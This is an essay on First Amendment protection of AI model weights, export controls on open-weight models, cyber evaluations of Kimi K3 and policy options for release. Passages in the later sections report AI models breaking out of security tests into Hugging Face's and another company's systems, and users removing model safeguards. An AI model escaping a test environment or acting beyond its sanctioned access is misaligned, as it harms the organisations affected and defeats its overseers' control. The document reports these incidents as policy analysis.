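Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which is still good law, the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. But it added that courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's interest in regulating it. It sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the export rules.

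A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did and restricted speech only incidentally. A court could therefore accept that weights are speech and still uphold a restriction on publishing them.

### Whether weights are speech

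No court has yet decided whether model weights are speech. The answer would strongly affect how closely judges examine a licensing rule. If the rule restricts speech directly, they may apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. If it restricts conduct and affects speech only incidentally, the government must show that the rule serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts speech no more than necessary.

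Rozenshtein, a law professor, argues that sharing weights is generally not speech. People write source code partly for other people to read, but nobody writes weights by hand, and even an expert cannot understand a model by reading billions of numbers. People share weights mainly so that computers can run them. He borrows an analogy from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to teach them how it works, but if that made the padlock speech, almost every object would be speech.

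A developer could reply that weights resemble scientific data, which people also cannot read in raw form. Rozenshtein answers that weights are used primarily to make a computer do something, not to describe the world. He accepts two limits to his argument. Posting weights as a protest against regulation would have some protection. Restricting weights might also violate the rights of people who use models to speak or to receive information, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights even if the game's object code is not speech.

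He considers the second limit unimportant in most cases, since most people use hosted models and do not need the weights. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, because the government's letter of June 2026 also cut off hosted models. People who study a model's internal workings or run it on private data need the weights in any case. Barthold argues in *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) that AI output is speech rather than conduct. If courts agree, users will have a stronger claim against a rule that keeps a model from them, even if the weights themselves are not speech.

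*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), by the lawyer Paradis, takes the opposite view for language models. It argues that their weights are data representing a huge collection of human expression. Developers choose what goes into that collection, and their choices shape what the model expresses. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated presenting a curated collection of other people's speech as expressive activity, even when algorithms do the curating.

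Paradis argues that it does not matter that people cannot read weights, because a digital photograph is protected even though people cannot read its raw data. He concedes that a model compresses its sources far more heavily than a photograph does and does not reproduce them faithfully, but he finds nothing in existing law that makes these differences decisive. His argument does not extend to models of protein folding or the game of Go. He also thinks some regulations could survive strict scrutiny, particularly in national security cases.

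The photograph comparison is weaker than it looks because a model's weights have no original to recover. Software turns a photograph's data back into the picture the photographer meant people to see, but a model's output depends on what each user asks. Existing case law therefore supports Rozenshtein's position on a rule that targets what a model can do. But Paradis's argument would be strong against a rule aimed at particular opinions in a model's output, such as one that refused licences for models trained on foreign propaganda.

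The choice of threshold affects both how well a restriction works and how easily developers could challenge it in court. A limit based on a model's dangerous answers is better targeted than one based on the number of operations used to train it. But developers could more easily argue that it restricts content, since a limit on training operations doesn't depend on what the model might express.

### Safeguards in a licensing system

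Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that although it is unclear whether weights are speech, any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. This would protect developers while the question remains open and help the system survive if a court later decides that weights are speech.

The Supreme Court set out the main protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The licensing body must decide within a short, fixed time. To refuse permission, it must go to court and prove its case, and the court must rule promptly. The Ninth Circuit panel in *Bernstein* faulted the encryption rules for lacking such safeguards. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept licensing of model releases even if the First Amendment applies, as long as the procedure is sound.

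Ordinary export licensing would not meet this standard. ECRA exempts decisions made under it from the general statute that lets people challenge federal agencies in court, although developers can still bring constitutional claims. The June letter took effect at once and left it to Anthropic to seek permission. BIS would need to include deadlines and prompt court review in any licensing rule for weights.

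Research papers have much stronger First Amendment protection than weights. Bernstein's paper was plainly speech, and Mark and Scher conclude that the amendment protects academic AI research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. They also expect it to protect training algorithms, which people write and discuss in readable code. A rule that let officials keep AI research secret would be a classic prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. A control on weights would therefore be much easier to defend if it did not cover papers and training code, just as the firearm exception does not cover discussion of gun files. But a rival with enough chips could use the published methods to train a similar model.

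### The Berman Amendment and the Legion lawsuit

The president can impose sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), but the act's Berman Amendment bars him from using it to restrict trade in "informational materials", such as books and films. If the president used IEEPA to stop a company from posting weights, the company could argue that the weights are informational materials.

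The amendment limits only the powers that IEEPA grants. The EAR are now issued under ECRA, a separate statute that has no such limit, as the Harvard Law Review essay on the June letter points out. The argument was stronger before 2018, because the previous export control statute had lapsed and presidents were using IEEPA to keep the EAR in effect.

Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, also raised the amendment in *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, the lawsuit it filed in Washington, DC, over the June letter. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek a temporary block on enforcement. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026) reported that the company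 argued the order exceeded both ECRA and IEEPA.

Commerce lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks and to cooperate with the government, according to the German broadcaster DW. No ruling has been reported in the case, and a court would probably now dismiss it as moot because Legion has regained access. Even a victory for Legion might not have settled whether the government could restrict the publication of weights, since Legion was suing over a hosted model whose weights it never had.

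## Whether open weights should stay outside export controls

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model close in ability to the best American ones. Some US officials then considered banning American companies from using Chinese open models, and dozens of technology companies signed a letter opposing restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) attributes the letter to the shock of Kimi K3's debut.

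Such a ban would restrict use inside the United States, so it would not depend on section 734.7 of the EAR. Narrowing the published-information exclusion would restrict what American developers may post. Public debate often conflates the two measures, although evidence against one may have little bearing on the other.

### What open release gives to rivals

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips partly to slow the development of military AI in China. Training a strong model takes many such chips, but a rival can download an open model instead of training one. In the chapter *Geopolitical Considerations* of its 2024 report on open weights, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an office of the Commerce Department, warns that open weights could undercut the chip controls and help "countries of concern" with tasks such as target recognition and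 combat simulation.

A developer that openly releases a model's weights also permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban users or repair safeguards, as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) explained in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Users can often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and can run copies that nobody monitors.

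The best-known example of military use involves Meta's Llama. In November 2024, Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on an early Llama model to gather intelligence and support operational decisions (republished in Dawn as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, 2024). Two of the researchers' three institutions belonged to the Chinese army's main research academy. In a separate paper, researchers at a state aircraft company described using Llama 2 to train electronic warfare strategies.

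Meta replied that its terms prohibited military use and that a single outdated model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. A Meta research executive doubted that ChatBIT's 100,000 military dialogue records could have added much. The ChatBIT researchers did not explain how they measured performance or say whether anyone had put the system into service, so the episode is better evidence of interest than of military gain. It also showed that licence terms are a weak safeguard, because Meta had few ways to enforce them once the model was public.

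NTIA did not recommend restricting open weights. It said their marginal risk to military and intelligence research, beyond what rivals could do anyway, was "unknown". OpenAI had told the agency that it could disrupt state-backed hackers only because they were using its hosted models. NTIA instead took this as evidence that adversaries may use closed models even when open ones are available. A later case supports both points. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a 2025 espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's closed coding agent against about thirty organisations. The model's safeguards did not prevent the campaign, but Anthropic detected it.

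Since then, Chinese developers have largely stopped needing American open models. CNAS (2026), a Washington national security think tank, reports that they build their own with smuggled American chips, computing power rented in overseas data centres, and distillation, which means training on the answers of American models, open or closed. The worry that Llama raised now applies mainly when a US developer publishes a model better than any China already has.

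### What Kimi K3 changed

Most of the leading open-weight models are now Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists Kimi K3, GLM 5.3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). A US limit on publication would not have kept any of these models from China.

UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities before its weights came out. It did better than every earlier open model but much worse than the best closed ones (CAISI, 2026). One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the previous best open model. Kimi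 K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The best closed models achieved it on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

The other test simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so six and seven times.

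These results were preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the models started with access to it. The testers switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the testers did. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

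Opponents of export controls can cite Kimi K3 as evidence that restricting American models of similar or lower ability would deny China nothing. Supporters can cite the same results to argue for restricting stronger models. In July 2026 the best closed American models could do things that no open model could, and publishing their weights would have given those abilities to everyone. The threshold in ECCN 4E091 was based on similar reasoning, since it was tied to the best open model.

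A limit on open weights could protect only a short lead for closed models. UK AISI found that the best open models it had tested, which did not yet include Kimi K3, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute cautioned that this does not predict how soon open models will catch up with the large improvement two closed models made in April 2026. A few months can still help people repair vulnerable software, even if they make little difference to a long military rivalry.

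Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, does not think bans on open-weight models address the main danger. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), he wrote that his primary fear is an authoritarian government building models more powerful than America's and using them for military dominance or repression. Such a government could do that without publishing its models.

### The cost of restriction to the United States

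The industry's case appears in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July hosted by Microsoft. Its signatories include Meta, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and the Linux Foundation. Microsoft counted more than 270 signatory organisations by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

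The signatories argue, as BIS did in 2025, that open weights help small companies and researchers. They add that open weights create competition and let customers keep control of their data. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace. They answer that defenders against cyberattack need models comparable to the attackers', and that outside researchers can find flaws in open models that a closed developer might miss. They also defend ordinary distillation and want the government to address unlawful copying with narrower measures.

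The letter never mentions export controls. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", a phrase that leaves room for later ones.

The argument that open weights help defenders gained an example in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face used a Chinese open model in its defence because the guardrails on American models got in the way. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, took this as proof that the guardrails had "impaired defensive security". A closed provider could lift such guardrails for vetted defenders, which would weaken the case for open weights, but a company under attack may not have time to apply.

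Many signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and Hugging Face needs models to distribute. Google's and OpenAI's interests are more mixed because both sell access to closed models. Anthropic does too, and it was the only leading American developer that refused to sign. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) observed that Anthropic was left alone defending a business model all three depend on. Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

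Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, has argued that open weights discourage investment in the most advanced models. The International Center for Law & Economics replied that he misunderstands how markets create value. It favours a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread.

Meta launched Muse Spark 1.1 as a closed model in July 2026 and promised to publish the weights of the next version, which it did on 15 October. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) also describes the release. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that Meta gave the model extra safety training and tested it for severe risks under its own framework before release. The licence has "limited commercial terms", which let many developers use the model for free. Meta claimed that the model was the most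 capable only among American open models.

Hugging Face says it advocates "responsible openness" in its policy work. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wants governments to regulate applications rather than models. A hiring tool, for example, should obey employment law whatever software it uses. The Next Web called the argument self-serving but also the clearest statement of the open-weights case. Regulating applications works well for harms that existing law assigns to an identifiable business, but it does less about a hacker who runs a model privately and has no application to regulate.

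Chinese open models have gained users. A July 2026 article in Lawfare reports that on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, their share of usage among the top models rose from under 2 per cent in late 2024 to about 61 per cent in 2026. These figures exclude customers who buy directly from a developer, as many users of closed American models do. Sharma compares China's strategy to Huawei's in telecoms, saying that China gives away the weights, sells the services around them and gains from other countries' dependence.

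However, this growth happened while American developers were free to publish, so US controls on open weights cannot have caused the Chinese lead. The lead owes more to American companies' decisions to keep their best models closed. A restriction could widen it by removing models such as Muse Spark Open, but keeping the published-information exclusion will not by itself produce American models that people prefer.

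### Enforcement after publication

Many opponents of a ban consider it unenforceable, since people copy popular weights around the world within minutes. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, disputes this. He opposes a blanket ban but wants the government to be able to outlaw models that fail a safety assessment. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he points out that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. Some people would still get a banned model, as some still get illegal guns, but ordinary businesses would avoid it.

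Large models strengthen his argument. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, too many for most people to run without rented hardware. But hardware is becoming less of an obstacle. Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, runs on two Apple desktop computers.

MacCarthy's argument is also better suited to domestic safety law than to export controls. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only decides who can use it easily. For domestic safety, making a dangerous model harder to get may be enough, because it would deter casual misuse. An export control has to keep the model from a foreign government, which needs only one successful download to run it on its own machines. MacCarthy accepts that US law has trouble reaching offshore facilities and proposes cooperating with China, using access to the American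 market as leverage.

Khawam, a former State Department lawyer who worked on export controls, argues that the controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but "only at the right chokepoints", which do not include weights that are already public.

### Who a restriction delays

A restriction might delay defenders more than the adversaries it targets. Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) examines this possibility mathematically. In its scenario, a laboratory has an AI model useful for both attack and defence. If the laboratory withholds it, well-resourced adversaries and ordinary defenders each look for a substitute, perhaps by theft, distillation or waiting for a foreign release. Each group's chance of finding one is constant over time, at a rate λ per year. A third group, opportunistic attackers, mostly act only if a model is easy to get.

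Releasing the model immediately, instead of withholding it, increases a group's expected capability at time *t* by *q*e^(−λ*t*), where *q* is how useful the model is to that group and e^(−λ*t*) is the chance that the group would still have no substitute. Commey's baseline annual values for λ are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. After a year of restriction, an adversary would have about a 39 per cent chance of still lacking a substitute and a defender about 50 per cent. If the model is equally useful to both, release therefore increases defenders' expected capability more than adversaries'.

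That result can easily reverse. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries as to defenders, so release helps adversaries more. Opportunistic attackers gain almost the full benefit of release, because few of them would have found a substitute.

Commey then compares four release policies by adding up benefits, harms and the loss from being unable to recall a model. In the table, a higher welfare score is better, and the last column covers 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

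| Release policy | Welfare score at baseline | Share of combinations in which it does best |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted or gated access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Selected defenders first, then everyone | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Safeguards built into the model deter some casual misuse, even though skilled users can remove them. Giving defenders a head start works only if they put the model to use before adversaries find a substitute. If adversaries are eight times as fast as defenders, a one-year head start succeeds only about 11 per cent of the time.

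Commey chose the inputs as illustrations, so the shares are not probabilities that a policy is right. The results also depend heavily on the input ranges. Hosted or gated access does best in 7.7 per cent of combinations when the ranges are narrow and 32.3 per cent when they are wide. Commey's model is more useful for showing what a government would need to measure before restricting a release, especially how soon each group could get a comparable AI model. If Chinese developers keep publishing strong models, defenders and adversaries may get substitutes at about the same time. A US restriction would then briefly delay defenders, adversaries and opportunistic attackers.

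### Review, tiers and computing power

Several proposals would leave most open models alone and focus on the few that might be dangerous. MacCarthy wants the government to include open-weight models in its pre-release review, which reportedly exempts them. He notes that Muse Spark 1.1 got into an outside company's systems during a security test. In his view, Meta's plan to publish the next version's weights was no reason to test that version less rigorously.

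Users can strip out an open model's safeguards, so a common objection is that testing them is pointless. MacCarthy answers that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too, but a better answer is to test what the model can do without them. According to Commey, OpenAI did something similar before publishing its gpt-oss models in 2025, by fine-tuning them for harmful purposes and evaluating the result. A review can inform a decision about release even if no safeguard lasts, but the government would need a legal power to stop publication to make that decision binding on the developer.

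Tiered release would set stricter conditions for more capable models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes basing openness on risk assessment and demonstrated safety, and finds that developers and governments share no standard for deciding when to release an advanced model. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that some future weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. Weights restricted in this way would probably already fall outside the published exclusion, because they would not be available to the public. BIS could then control their export without amending section 734.7, but developers could still choose to publish their weights instead.

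Controls on computing power apply before a model's release, when a developer trains it, and afterward, when someone runs it at scale. They avoid most of the First Amendment difficulty because they restrict hardware instead of publication. Their record is disputed. The Lawfare article calls the chip controls a "cautionary tale" because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed while they were in force, and suggests they may have spurred China's progress. An essay in Just Security argues that controls can buy time but cannot determine who leads in AI when open releases spread advances around the world.

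CNAS's account of smuggling and overseas data centres suggests instead that Chinese developers advanced partly by getting around the controls. The trouble they took to get American chips also suggests that they still need them. If so, better enforcement could slow the training of future Chinese models, including open ones that no change to the published-information exclusion would affect.
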